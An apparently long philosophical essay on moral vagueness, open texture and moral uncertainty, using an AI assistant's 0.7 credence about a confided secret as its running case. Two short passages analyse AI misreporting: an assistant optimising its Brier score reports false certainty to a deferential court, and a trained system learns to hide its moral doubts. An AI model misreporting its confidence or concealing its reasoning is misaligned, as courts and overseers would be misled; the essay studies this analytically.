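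Perhaps, then, small differences in usage don't affect what "permissible" refers to. One explanation is that a single moral property stands out so clearly that everyone's word refers to it. But then the word has a precise boundary, and language isn't the source of the vagueness. If several properties stand out equally, and usage helps determine which one the word refers to, the anthropologist's surveys matter again. Schoenfield argues that theories that attribute the vagueness to ignorance also fail, and concludes that realists should accept vagueness in the moral facts themselves. She doesn't defend the idea that the world can be vague, and acknowledges that some readers will take her argument as a reason to doubt moral realism or moral vagueness instead.

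Other philosophers resist this conclusion. Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, argues that a word such as "wrong" gets its meaning from its role in practical matters such as deciding what to do. So communities that draw the line in slightly different places can still be talking about the same thing. If several precise properties suit the role equally well, it is vague which of them the word refers to. Sud admits that this commits a realist to many precise moral properties (wrong₁, wrong₂ and so on), which not everyone will find attractive. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, argues that recent objections to an epistemicist account of moral vagueness fail.

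The answer affects what evidence the assistant should look for. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, so it may be very good at predicting whether people would call "I understand" a promise. If the boundary of "promise" depends on usage, those predictions are evidence of whether it was one. But if Schoenfield is right about "permissible", the model can't use the same skill to determine whether breaking the promise would be permissible.

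Moral vagueness is harder for expressivists to explain. They think that moral judgments express practical attitudes, such as disapproval, and don't describe moral facts. They can't easily say that moral facts are indeterminate, or that moral words don't settle which of several properties they refer to, because they don't explain moral language in terms of facts or properties. Gamester suggests that they explain instead what it is to *think* a moral question is indeterminate. On his account, it means thinking that the non-moral facts don't justify a verdict either way, however much we learn about them.

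He then offers a theory of when this is so. Inquirers try to improve their moral outlook by their own standards, for example by becoming better informed or more consistent. A verdict is stable if it would survive every further improvement. A moral claim is determinately true if it is the only stable verdict that any reasonable inquirer could reach. A claim is indeterminate if neither it nor its negation meets this condition. This can happen because inquirers never reach a stable verdict or because different reasonable inquirers reach opposite ones.

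So if reasonable people would disagree forever about telling the daughter, Gamester would say that the question has no determinate answer. The probability that telling her is determinately right would then be 0, whatever proportion of them approve. He recognises that his theory might make too many moral questions indeterminate, and suggests that a stricter standard for who counts as reasonable would reduce the number. He also leaves open whether people should reject an indeterminate claim, suspend judgment or have middling confidence in it, so his account doesn't by itself justify giving the claim any particular probability.

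### Three tests for a borderline 0.7

The theories give very different results on the three tests. In each test, the assistant knows all the ordinary facts, and the claim is that "I understand" was a promise.

| Theory | Is there something true or false for the number to be about? | Must it obey the rules of probability? | Could evidence change or score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Yes, where a hidden boundary lies | Yes | Usage data might change it, but nobody could score it |
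| Supervaluationism | Not whether it was a promise, only how many sharpenings count it as one | Yes, because proportions do | Usage data might change it, but there is no outcome to score |
| The classical view in Williams | Yes, but it is indeterminate which | Yes, and it must be 1 or 0 | No further fact would settle which |
| Smith's expected truth | The claim is true to some degree | Not in general | Better estimates of the degree might change it, but nobody could settle a bet |
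| Edgington's verities | The claim is close to clear truth to some degree | Yes | As for Smith |
| Schiffer's partial belief | Yes, but not determinately | No | No, because the assistant is already in the best position to judge |

Gamester's account isn't in the table because it can be combined with several of the accounts that are. For moral claims, it also adds a kind of evidence that the others don't require, namely further moral reflection, which could change someone's view of whether a question is indeterminate.

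The assistant's 0.7 is an ordinary credence in an unknown fact only if epistemicism is true. Even then, it would be like a credence about the coin in the sealed box, and we could never check whether the assistant was well calibrated about borderline promises.

The assistant's developers could avoid this problem by adopting a rule, for example that any reply which doesn't refuse a request for secrecy counts as a promise. Doctors do much the same when they define a stroke, but their definition still leaves something to predict. Everyone already knows what the assistant said to the man, so under the developers' rule the probability that it had promised would be 1.

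## What if a value word was never made for the case at hand?

Even if we had a rule about which replies count as promises, we still wouldn't know whether the man "confided" in the assistant, since people have mostly used that word for secrets told to other people. The 0.7 might be the assistant's answer to this question, and people's past use of the word may not determine the right answer.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this feature of words in 1945 and called it open texture. According to Shapiro and Roberts's *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019), a word has open texture if there could be something to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, because neither the word's established use nor any other fact decides the matter.

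### The cat that came back to life

Waismann imagines checking whether there is a cat next door. You can look at it, stroke it and hear it purr. But suppose the animal later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Our use of "cat" doesn't settle whether it would be a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, because nobody has ever needed it to.

Even "gold" has this weakness, according to Waismann. A substance might look like gold and pass every chemical test for gold, but also emit a new sort of radiation. We define gold only well enough to tell it from the other metals we know about.

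Vague words cause trouble in everyday use because people regularly meet borderline cases, such as a pile that is barely a heap. "Gold" might cause no such trouble, since jewellers could agree about every sample ever tested, but the word would still be unsettled for the radiating substance. Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture. We can decide to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres, because we know that the doubtful cases differ in height. Writing a similar rule for a surprise would require knowing what kind of surprise it will be.

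There are already cases that the word "mother" was not made for. Shapiro and Roberts quote Simon Blackburn's observation that technology can separate the woman who produces the egg, the woman who carries the foetus and the woman who brings up the child. Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which of them is the "real" mother.

Philosophers disagree about how much open texture differs from vagueness. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* criticises Waismann for treating open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and for failing to separate what a word means from what we can find out. Shapiro and Roberts see no need to decide whether one is a kind of the other.

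I think "confide" is much like "mother". Until recently, anything that could understand a secret and repeat it to the person it concerned was a human being, with loyalties and a reputation to lose. People "confide in" diaries, but nobody accuses a diary of betraying them. The assistant can answer and repeat what it hears, as a friend can, but it isn't a person. We could make "confide" more precise in the usual ways, by specifying how private the conversation must be, how serious the secret is and whether the speaker has to ask for silence. The man's conversation could meet all these conditions, and we still wouldn't know whether a person can confide in a machine.

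### No vehicles in the park

Lawyers know this problem from an example by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought that rules have a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. He later borrowed Waismann's term "open texture" for this uncertainty, though most of his examples are ordinary borderline cases, such as bicycles, which were already familiar in 1958. A hobbyist's camera drone is closer to what Waismann had in mind, because someone writing the rule then would not have known of such a thing.

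Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with a case that ought to belong to the core, since a truck is clearly a vehicle. Some local patriots want to put a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller concluded that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. If Fuller is right, the assistant couldn't decide what to do just by settling whether the man "confided". It would also have to consider what the rule against betraying confidences is for.

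Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, asked people which objects are vehicles. Sytsma, in *Ordinary Meaning and Consilience of Evidence*, gives approximate figures for laypeople's answers. More than 90 percent called a car, a bus, a truck and a golf cart vehicles. About 85 percent said the same of an ambulance, 75 percent of an aeroplane and 65 percent of a bicycle, but fewer than 25 percent of a toy car. In a later experiment with more objects, fewer than 20 percent called a drone a vehicle, and about half called a wooden canoe one. Law students and judges were also split about evenly on the canoe, so legal training didn't produce more agreement. About 5 percent of each group said that even cars and buses are not vehicles, which gives some idea of how many answers were careless.

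Tobia suggests that there may be no clear fact about whether a canoe is a vehicle. To get from such percentages to the meaning of a word, someone has to choose a cutoff, and Tobia tries 50, 75 and 90 percent without endorsing any of them. A bicycle is a vehicle at the first cutoff but not at the second. (The percentages are shares of people, so they aren't credences that the objects are vehicles.)

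The answers also change when people read a rule instead of a bare word. In a study by Klapper and colleagues, which Sytsma discusses, people judged what a ban on vehicles in a public place prohibited. Across all versions of the story, 80 percent thought it prohibited cars, 66 percent mopeds, 31 percent bicycles and 29 percent skateboards. When the story explained that a skateboarder had crashed into a family, the figures for bicycles and skateboards rose to 60 and 59 percent. This supports Fuller, since ordinary readers seem to consider a rule's purpose without prompting. But when Tobia tested a park rule with no stated purpose, slightly fewer than half of the participants counted bicycles. That is lower than for the bare word but higher than in Klapper and colleagues' study, so the results probably also depend on the wording and on which other objects were listed.

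### Asking a model what people mean

Some judges now consult language models about the ordinary meaning of words. The American judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots what "landscaping" means in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how stable such answers are. They took 138 insurance disputes that other researchers had put to more than 1,300 people and asked 15 models about each one in nine wordings. One wording merely changed "yes or no" to "no or yes". Another asked whether the model *disagreed* that the policyholder was *not* covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave each verdict at least once.

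That figure makes the models look worse than they were. Double negatives confuse people too, and many of the models were small. GPT-4, which matched human opinion best, gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 disputes. Its judgments were still an unreliable guide to what people think. With the simplest wording and the best possible reading of its probabilities, GPT-4 predicted the human majority 83 percent of the time, while always guessing "covered" would have been right 61 percent of the time. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17 percent of people agreed.

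Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, got a more favourable result from 180 court cases in which a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text. Thousands of lawyers and laypeople interpreted the disputed words. The judges had chosen the majority's reading in about four cases out of five, and the best model chose it about as often. Accuracy stayed fairly steady across models and temperature settings. The models could rarely name the case they were judging, which makes it less likely that they were remembering the outcome.

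These two studies don't really conflict, because a model can give steady answers when its temperature changes and still change its answer when the question is reworded. A lawyer who wants a particular answer can therefore keep rewording the question until the model gives it.

A third study, Kruse's *The Ordinary Meaning Bot* (2026), had GPT-4o play the parts of the 2,835 participants in Tobia's largest experiment instead of asking the model for a verdict. It found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and real distributions of answers. This is encouraging, but comparing whole distributions can miss errors about particular objects that cancel out. Tobia's results had also been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training, a concern Kruse addresses.

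Newer models may well be more stable than these. But a model that perfectly predicted how people use "vehicle" would have learned this from a vast record of people using it. The record for confiding in machines is much smaller, and if the value word has open texture here, that record doesn't contain the answer.

### A meaning already fixed

The 0.7 could still be an ordinary credence if the meaning of "confide" extends beyond how anyone has used it so far. Many philosophers think the names of natural kinds work like this. On their view, "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying structure as the samples we started with. Scientists can therefore discover whether a new substance is gold, and someone can be 70 percent confident of the answer beforehand.

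"Confide" is unlikely to name a natural kind. Shapiro and Roberts point out that how we classify things depends on what we are doing. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. An engineer who wants to know where the man's secret is stored might group the assistant with the diary, and a nurse who wants to know whom he trusts might group it with his friends.

Epistemicists, who think that even vague words have hidden boundaries, would say that "confide" already either covers the machine or doesn't. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, discusses Scott Soames's argument that, on this view, a judge would have to give a skateboard the status it "most probably" already has. On this argument, a skateboard is more probably a vehicle than not, because it is more like a car than like things that clearly aren't vehicles. But in Tobia's survey,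 a clear majority of lay participants said a skateboard is *not* a vehicle, which makes me doubt that similarity is a good enough guide to support such a probability.

If there is a hidden fact, the 0.7 can be an ordinary credence, but nobody could ever score it for accuracy, as with a borderline promise.

### A forecast of the decision

The assistant could instead forecast what other people will decide. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that law consisted of "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this reading, the 0.7 might mean "If this case reaches the state's highest court by 2030, the court will rule that he confided in the assistant." This is an ordinary forecast, and it passes the three tests for the same reasons as the one about the man's stroke. The assistant can improve its estimate by studying the judges' earlier rulings.

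But the forecast is about the court, and courts make mistakes. A forecast of what the whole community will decide has a different problem, because the community may never give a yes or no. According to Shapiro and Roberts, speakers can decide a new kind of case one way or the other, but they can also let the word acquire two senses or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". In fifty years, people may have a separate verb for telling things to machines, and a forecaster has to say in advance how that outcome would count.

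The assistant's forecast can also change what it is forecasting. Suppose the court asks for the assistant's forecast and gives it some weight, so that if the assistant reports *q*, the chance that the court rules "confided" is 0.4 + 0.5*q*. Reporting 0.7 makes the chance 0.75, so the report is too low. The only accurate report is 0.8, because 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8.

An assistant that tries to get the best Brier score won't report 0.8. With this court, its expected score for a report of *q* is 0.4 − 0.3*q*, and lower is better. The accurate report of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16, while a report of 1 has 0.10. So the assistant does best by claiming to be certain, although the court would then have a 10 percent chance of ruling the other way. Normally a forecaster should expect a worse score for reporting anything other than her credence, but this assumes that the report doesn't affect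 the outcome.

A more deferential court makes things worse. Suppose it almost always adopts whichever answer the assistant considers more likely, so that the chance of "confided" is 0.95 after any report above 0.5 and 0.05 after any other. The assistant would then be well calibrated whether it reported 0.95 or 0.05, and its choice would in effect decide the case. Something similar could happen without a court, since people may start to say they have confided in a widely used assistant if it keeps telling them so.

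### Possibilities nobody has listed

Someone has to specify a set of possibilities before anyone can assign probabilities to them. Open texture matters most when nobody has thought of the relevant possibility. As Margalit puts it in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can determine how a word applies in every situation, because we can't imagine every situation in which we might apply it.

A simple remedy is to add "something else" to the list and give it a probability of, say, 0.1. Philosophers of science call this a catch-all hypothesis. The probabilities still add up to 1, and the forecaster is no longer certain that her list is complete. But to update on new evidence, she needs to know how probable that evidence would be if "something else" were true, and she can't work that out without specifying what it is. For the same reason, she can't work out how good or bad an action would be in that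 case.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how often new kinds of things will turn up. One method, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the number of kinds seen exactly once. If an assistant has heard 1,000 secrets, and 20 of them were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next secret will be of a new kind is about 20/1,000, or 2 percent. This assumes the next secret comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which is a bad assumption just after a new technology arrives. The estimate also doesn't determine what the assistant should do with the new secret.

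In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that when someone thinks of a new possibility, the old ones must keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the assistant gives 0.7 to "he confided in the assistant" and 0.3 to "he confided in no one". Somebody then suggests a third possibility, that he confided in the company that runs the assistant, whose staff can read its records. If the assistant gives this 0.2, the other two must share the remaining 0.8 in the ratio 7 to 3, which makes them 0.56 and 0.24.

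The rule gives no method for choosing the 0.2. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have argued that it can also give the wrong answer, because a new possibility may count against some of the old ones more than others. That could easily happen here. If the main reason for thinking he confided in the assistant was that he obviously trusted *something*, the new suggestion explains his trust in another way, and "he confided in the assistant" should lose more than its proportional share of probability.

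I don't think any of these methods fully solves the problem of open texture, because a list of possibilities can be logically complete and still leave us unable to tell which one came true. A will written before anyone had heard of surrogacy might leave a ring to "the mother of my first grandchild". The family are 95 percent sure that this will be Ann, and give the other 5 percent to "someone other than Ann". Then the first grandchild grows from Ann's egg in another woman's womb. Everyone knows what happened, but they can't tell whether the 95 percent forecast came true. A larger catch-all wouldn't have helped, since "someone other than Ann" already covered everything that "Ann" didn't.

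### What the court ought to decide

Somebody still has to award the ring, and the assistant still has to speak or keep quiet. The 0.7 might then be about how people *should* extend the word. One way to decide that is to look at the rule's purpose. In Silk's account of Soames's example, one town bans vehicles from its park to reduce pollution, and another bans them because overcrowding has caused accidents. If the existing meaning of "vehicle" doesn't settle whether a skateboard is one, a judge has good reason to allow skateboards in the first park and ban them in the second.

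Soames thinks epistemicists can't justify treating the two parks differently, because on their view the skateboard already either is or isn't a vehicle. Silk replies that the lawmakers' purpose may help determine what their word means. He adds that even if "vehicle" has a hidden boundary, the law might permit a judge to decide either way, and the decision could change what the word means from then on. So a credence about the existing meaning needn't determine what the judge should do.

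People protect confidences for more than one reason. Doing so lets someone in trouble ask for help without fear, and it protects the relationship between the person who tells a secret and the person who hears it. Suppose the assistant puts the probability that people ought to count the man's secret as confided at 0.9 if the first reason is the one that matters, and at 0.3 if the second is. If it also assigns a probability of 2/3 to the first reason being the one that matters and 1/3 to the second, the overall probability is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7.

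Researchers could gather evidence about the 0.9, for example by finding out whether patients stop admitting to missed pills once they learn that assistants pass this information on. The two-thirds is harder to check because it is the probability that one reason for keeping secrets, rather than the other, is what matters morally.

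## Can there be a probability that an action is morally right?

No amount of evidence about the man, the public or the word "confide" would settle the assistant's doubt about why confidences matter. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, which is doubt about which moral claims or theories are correct rather than about the facts of a case. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know exactly what the nets would do and still not know whether she is obliged to buy them, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers.

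The assistant could be in Alice's position. Its 0.7 would then be a credence that telling the daughter is morally right.

### Matching values and being right

An action can match people's values and still be wrong. In many past societies most free people accepted slavery, so an adviser there could have been certain that returning a runaway slave matched their values. If moral facts don't depend on what people think, doing so was still wrong.

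If "human values" means what people *should* value, or what they would value if their moral beliefs were correct, the assistant can't estimate whether an action matches them without estimating what is right. If the phrase means what people do value, or what the man would endorse after his week of thinking, the probability doesn't depend directly on moral truth. Moral truth may still matter indirectly, because the man may want above all to do right by his daughter, whatever that involves. His endorsement would then depend on what he concludes about right and wrong. That conclusion could be mistaken, so the assistant would have to predict it without necessarily sharing it.

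Some philosophical arguments would make the probability that an action is right very different from the probability that it matches human values. Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the idea that natural selection favoured moral attitudes that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were correct. Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that these arguments recommend drastic revisions to human values, and that alignment research had not discussed them. A system that accepted one could still be sure that telling the daughter matches what people value, but much less sure that it is right.

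This is a problem for a system that is supposed to be certain it should match human values. Philosophers don't agree on what morality is, so a careful reasoner should be unsure, and several of the accounts they take seriously allow that human values could be wrong. Suppose the assistant gives 0.8 to the view that whatever matches human values is right, and 0.2 to the view that right and wrong are independent of what people value. If it thinks telling the daughter is as likely to be right as not on the second view, then even if it is certain that telling her matches human values, its credence that telling her is right is only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The assistant might also take seriously the idea that an agent should do what *that agent* would value on reflection, and an AI system's values on reflection might not match anyone else's.

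A developer who trains a system to be unconditionally committed to human values might therefore accidentally penalise good philosophical reasoning. The system could learn to deny that moral facts exist, because that position fits the commitment best, or it could learn to hide its doubts. This argument assumes that a system's philosophical conclusions affect what it does. A developer might reduce this effect by using one system to study moral philosophy and another to follow instructions, though it is unclear how much of the conflict would remain.

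### Betting on a digit of pi

It sounds odd to say that a moral theory has a 35 percent probability of being true, but not that there is a 35 percent chance of rain. *Decision making under moral uncertainty* (Sepielli 2018) counts such intermediate probabilities among the three most serious worries about treating moral doubt much like factual doubt. They sound odd partly because basic moral truths, if there are any, seem to be necessary. Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, doesn't switch between true and false from day to day.

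MacAskill and colleagues reply that mathematical truths are also necessary, yet people can assign probabilities to them. The 1,000th digit of pi could not have been different, but someone who hasn't worked it out should give a probability of 0.1 to its being a 7, and should pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is. That probability reflects the person's ignorance and doesn't require the digit to be the result of a chance process.

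The reply conflicts with standard probability theory, which gives every necessary truth a probability of 1 and every necessary falsehood a probability of 0. The 0.1 therefore breaks the rules whether or not the digit is a 7. MacAskill and colleagues accept that somebody has to develop a theory of probability that permits such credences, but they leave that for another time. They point out that everyone needs such a theory, because people are reasonably unsure about mathematics too.

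The comparison is also weaker in one respect, because a computer can quickly settle the bet on pi but no similar calculation would settle a bet on utilitarianism.

### Two theories and three options

If the assistant can have credences in moral theories, it needs a way to act on them. MacAskill and colleagues defend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to that theory. To find the expected choiceworthiness, the assistant multiplies the option's choiceworthiness under each theory by its own credence in that theory and adds up the results.

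Suppose the assistant knows all the relevant facts. It gives a probability of 0.7 to a "welfare view", on which only the man's health and happiness matter, and 0.3 to a "trust view", on which betraying a secret is seriously wrong.

| Option | Welfare view (0.7) | Trust view (0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the daughter | 10 | −30 | −2.0 |
| Urge him to tell her | 6 | −1 | 3.9 |
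| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the right option is the most choiceworthy one, telling her is right with probability 0.7, yet it has the lowest expected choiceworthiness. Urging him has the highest, even though it is certain not to be right, because each view ranks another option above it. In this respect it resembles the doctor's safe but imperfect drug.

A simpler rule would be to follow the theory with the highest credence, which here means telling her. But the result then depends on how finely we divide theories. Suppose the assistant realises that its welfare view is three slightly different views, with credences of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, which all favour telling her. The trust view now has the highest credence, so under this rule the assistant must stay silent, although its opinion of the case hasn't changed.

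Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem, since the three credences still add up to 0.7. The rule resembles a position held by some seventeenth-century Jesuits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it, while the stricter Jansenists condemned any action with even a small probability of being wrong. The Jansenist rule would forbid every option in the table, because each might be wrong. The Jesuit rule ignores how wrong an option might be, so the assistant would tell her even if the −30 were −3,000.

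Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman think moral credences shouldn't guide action at all, though neither of their arguments shows that such credences don't exist. Weatherson argues that someone who hedges between moral theories cares about rightness as such, which he considers a kind of fetish, when she should care about people and their suffering. Harman argues that if moral beliefs determined what a person ought to do, ignorance of basic morality would be an excuse, and she thinks it isn't one.

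MacAskill and colleagues have a good reply on the practical question. In their example, Sophie is unsure whether chickens are persons, and she can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. If factual doubt counts towards her decision and moral doubt doesn't, she might need to find out which kind she has before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

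### How bad is a betrayal, in units of health?

The calculation in the table assumes that both columns use the same unit, which neither view guarantees. A theory can rank options, and gambles between options, without fixing a unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Suppose we divide the trust view's numbers by ten, which makes them −3, −0.1 and 0. On that view, silence is still best, urging him is slightly worse, and telling her is far worse than both. But telling her moves from last place to first overall, with an expected choiceworthiness of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1, compared with 4.17 for urging him.

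Even closely related theories can be hard to compare. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Brian Hedden's example of a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If each of the original 6 billion people has 1 unit of happiness, the policy raises the total by 6 billion units and lowers the average by half a unit. Someone who treats a unit of total happiness as equal to a unit of average happiness must support the policy unless she is 12 billion times as confident that we should maximise the average as that we should maximise the total. Hedden concludes that no choice of units makes such comparisons sensible.

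Other comparisons seem easy. Suppose two views agree about everything except whether betraying a secret is bad in itself. They then agree about how much the man's health matters, so the assistant can measure everything else against it. MacAskill and colleagues make this point with two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes, however, that such shared ground is unlikely between, say, a utilitarian theory and a Kantian one.

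A third approach is to rescale the theories so that each has equal influence per unit of credence. Ted Lockhart proposed making the gap between the best and worst available options the same under every theory. In the home-care case, that means dividing the trust view's numbers by three, and urging him then beats telling her by 4.1 to 4.0. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord proposed equalising the variance instead, which measures how spread out a theory's numbers are across all possible options. If the three options in the table were the only possible ones, telling her would win by about 4.3 to 4.1. Both ideas of equal influence sound reasonable, but they lead to opposite decisions in this case.

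MacAskill and colleagues think such rules are useful when theories really are incomparable, but wrong as a general account of how theories compare. Their example has three possible worlds: one with no sentient creatures, one with 100 humans, and one with 100 humans and 800 animals. Suppose one theory values only humans, at 1 each, and a broader theory also values animals, at 0.5 each. The third world is then worth 100 on the humans-only theory and 500 on the broader one. To give both theories the same range, we would divide the broader theory's values by five. Someone who came to believe that animals matter would then have to value each human a fifth as much as before.

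Absolute prohibitions cause a further problem. If betraying a secret were infinitely wrong on the trust view, telling the daughter would have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, even if the assistant's credence in that view were only one in a million.

None of this changes the 0.7. An assistant's credences in the two views could be reasonable and still leave open what it should do, because they don't determine how the stakes under one view compare with the stakes under the other.

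### If there is nothing to be right about

A credence must be about something that can be true or false. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) distinguish three doubts about normative truth: whether any exists independently of our minds, whether it is the same for everyone, and whether we have a reliable way of finding out about it.

If moral realists are right that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, then "telling her is right" is either true or false, and the 0.7 can be a credence that it is true, much like a credence about pi.

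Error theorists agree that moral claims try to describe such facts, but think the facts don't exist. On this view, "Telling her is right" and "Telling her is wrong" are both false. Suppose the assistant gives error theory a probability of 0.2, and gives telling her a 0.7 chance of being right if there are moral facts. Its overall credence that telling her is right should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. It should give 0.24 to there being a moral fact that not telling her is better, and 0.2 to there being no moral facts. If it reported 0.7, that would be a *conditional* probability, and a reader would need to know that it assumes there are moral facts. The decision may be the same either way, because if error theory gives every option a choiceworthiness of zero, including it shrinks all the differences between options by a fifth without changing their order.

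Relativists hold that an action is right or wrong only relative to some moral standard, such as the one a community accepts. The assistant can be uncertain about what each standard implies. It might be 90 percent sure that telling her is right by the standards of the man's generation, and 50 percent sure that it is right by the standards of his daughter's. But the average, 70 percent, isn't the probability of anything unless there is a further fact about which standard applies.

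Non-cognitivists, including expressivists, object on more basic grounds. They think a moral judgment is fundamentally a desire or a similar attitude, not a belief. Beliefs come in degrees from 0 to 1, but it isn't obvious what it would mean to disapprove of an action to degree 0.7.

### One desire, three jobs

Michael Smith (2009), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, an essay first published in 2002, turned this into a precise challenge. Moral judgments vary in three ways:

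- **Certitude** is how confident a person is in the judgment.
- **Importance** is how good or bad she judges the thing to be.
- **Robustness** is how well her confidence would survive new information and further thought.

Certitude and importance can vary separately. A nurse might be nearly certain that gossiping about a patient is slightly wrong, and only half sure that helping a patient to die is gravely wrong. Desires seem to have only two features that could explain such differences, their strength and their stability. If stability explains robustness, then strength has to explain both certitude and importance, which it can't do because the nurse is more certain of the less important judgment.

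Treating certitude as a kind of stability doesn't help, because a person can be very confident in a moral opinion without holding it for long. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who swings between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper she has read.

In *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, Ridge (2003) replied that a moral judgment can combine a desire with a belief. The nurse wants to do whatever a certain kind of advisor would recommend, and she believes this advisor would tell her not to gossip. Her certitude is her confidence in that ordinary belief, and the importance is how strongly she thinks the advisor would object. Neither the desire nor the belief is a belief in a moral fact, so the theory is still non-cognitivist. In *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, Lenman (2003) independently gave a similar answer, in which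 the advisor is an improved version of the person herself.

This account has trouble with doubt about the advisor. The nurse could be certain that a calm, fully informed advisor would tell her to keep a secret, and still wonder whether such an advisor is right. Ridge acknowledged this gap, but thought it affected only a narrow range of cases and that ordinary people might not have degrees of confidence about such things at all. The gap isn't narrow for the assistant, because its whole 0.7 came from this kind of doubt, between the welfare view and the trust view.

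Ridge later tried to fill the gap by making certitude depend partly on how strong a person's desire to follow the advisor is relative to their other desires. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson objected that, on this view, if the nurse fell in love, her other desires would grow and she would become less certain of all her moral judgments. If the desire were measured on its own, she would lose her moral certainty whenever she was depressed.

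### Being for blaming

Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, took a different approach, using the older Frege–Geach problem of explaining what moral words mean inside more complex sentences. The problem arises even with "not". If "gossiping is wrong" expresses disapproval of gossiping, and "gossiping is not wrong" expresses toleration of it, a non-cognitivist has to explain why these two attitudes contradict each other.

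Mark Schroeder proposed a solution that uses a single basic attitude, "being for". Someone who thinks gossiping is wrong is *for blaming* people for it, while someone who thinks it isn't wrong is *for not blaming* them. The two people have the same attitude toward conflicting contents, as people with contradictory beliefs do.

Sepielli saw that this structure allows two scales. Certitude is how strongly a person is for blaming, and importance is how much blame she is for. The nurse is strongly for putting a little blame on gossips, and weakly for putting a lot of blame on people who help patients die. Sepielli argues that any version of non-cognitivism with a chance of solving the Frege–Geach problem can also answer Michael Smith's objection.

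Bykvist and Olson raise several objections to this account in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* (2012). Being for something is supposed to motivate people, so a listless person will be less strongly for things, but listlessness shouldn't make her less certain that charity is good. The attitude can also have irrelevant causes. If a demon threatened to torture your family unless you were for praising some practice, you might become strongly for praising it without becoming more confident that it was right. And people can be more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than that they should maximise happiness, which is hard to explain if the first certainty is a belief and the second is more like a desire.

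Their last objection starts from the rule that whatever is certain has probability 1. "Gossiping is wrong or it isn't" is certain, so Sepielli's account requires everyone to be completely for *blaming or not blaming* gossips. If the nurse is for blaming them only to degree 0.9, she is more strongly for "blaming or not blaming" than for blaming. Bykvist and Olson compare this to someone who is more strongly for being happy or not happy than for being happy. It is hard to see what that person could want, since everyone is either happy or not happy.

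In *Normative certitude for expressivists*, Ridge (2018) gives up his earlier account and argues that Michael Smith's challenge rests on the mistake of looking for certitude inside the judgment. A standard view of ordinary credence, which goes back to Ramsey, ties it to a person's dispositions to bet, where betting includes anything she would risk on a claim. If this view is right, Ridge says, non-cognitivists can say the same about moral credences as realists do. The nurse's certainty about her moral judgment would then show in what she would give up for it.

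This may be the most promising answer, and it brings back the question of who settles the bet. Ridge reports James Dreier's remark that neither realists nor non-cognitivists can really explain what it would be to win a bet on a fundamental moral claim. To separate the nurse's certitude from her sense of importance, we would want to offer her a prize that she gets only if gossiping is wrong, but nobody can arrange that. Ridge agrees that both sides face this worry but thinks both can do better than Dreier suggests.

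Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, accepts that non-cognitivists should treat moral doubt as ambivalence, a conflict between attitudes, rather than as uncertain belief. On this account, ambivalence calls for a different response than uncertainty does. If Makins is right, an assistant that reports a 0.7 probability that telling her is right has described a conflict between attitudes as if it were uncertainty about a fact.

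### Sixty percent for utilitarianism

Researchers who want to build moral uncertainty into a machine need numbers, which they get from surveys. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) treat the moral credence in a theory as a proxy for the proportion of a group that endorses using it. A footnote adds that the number may also represent one individual's confidence.

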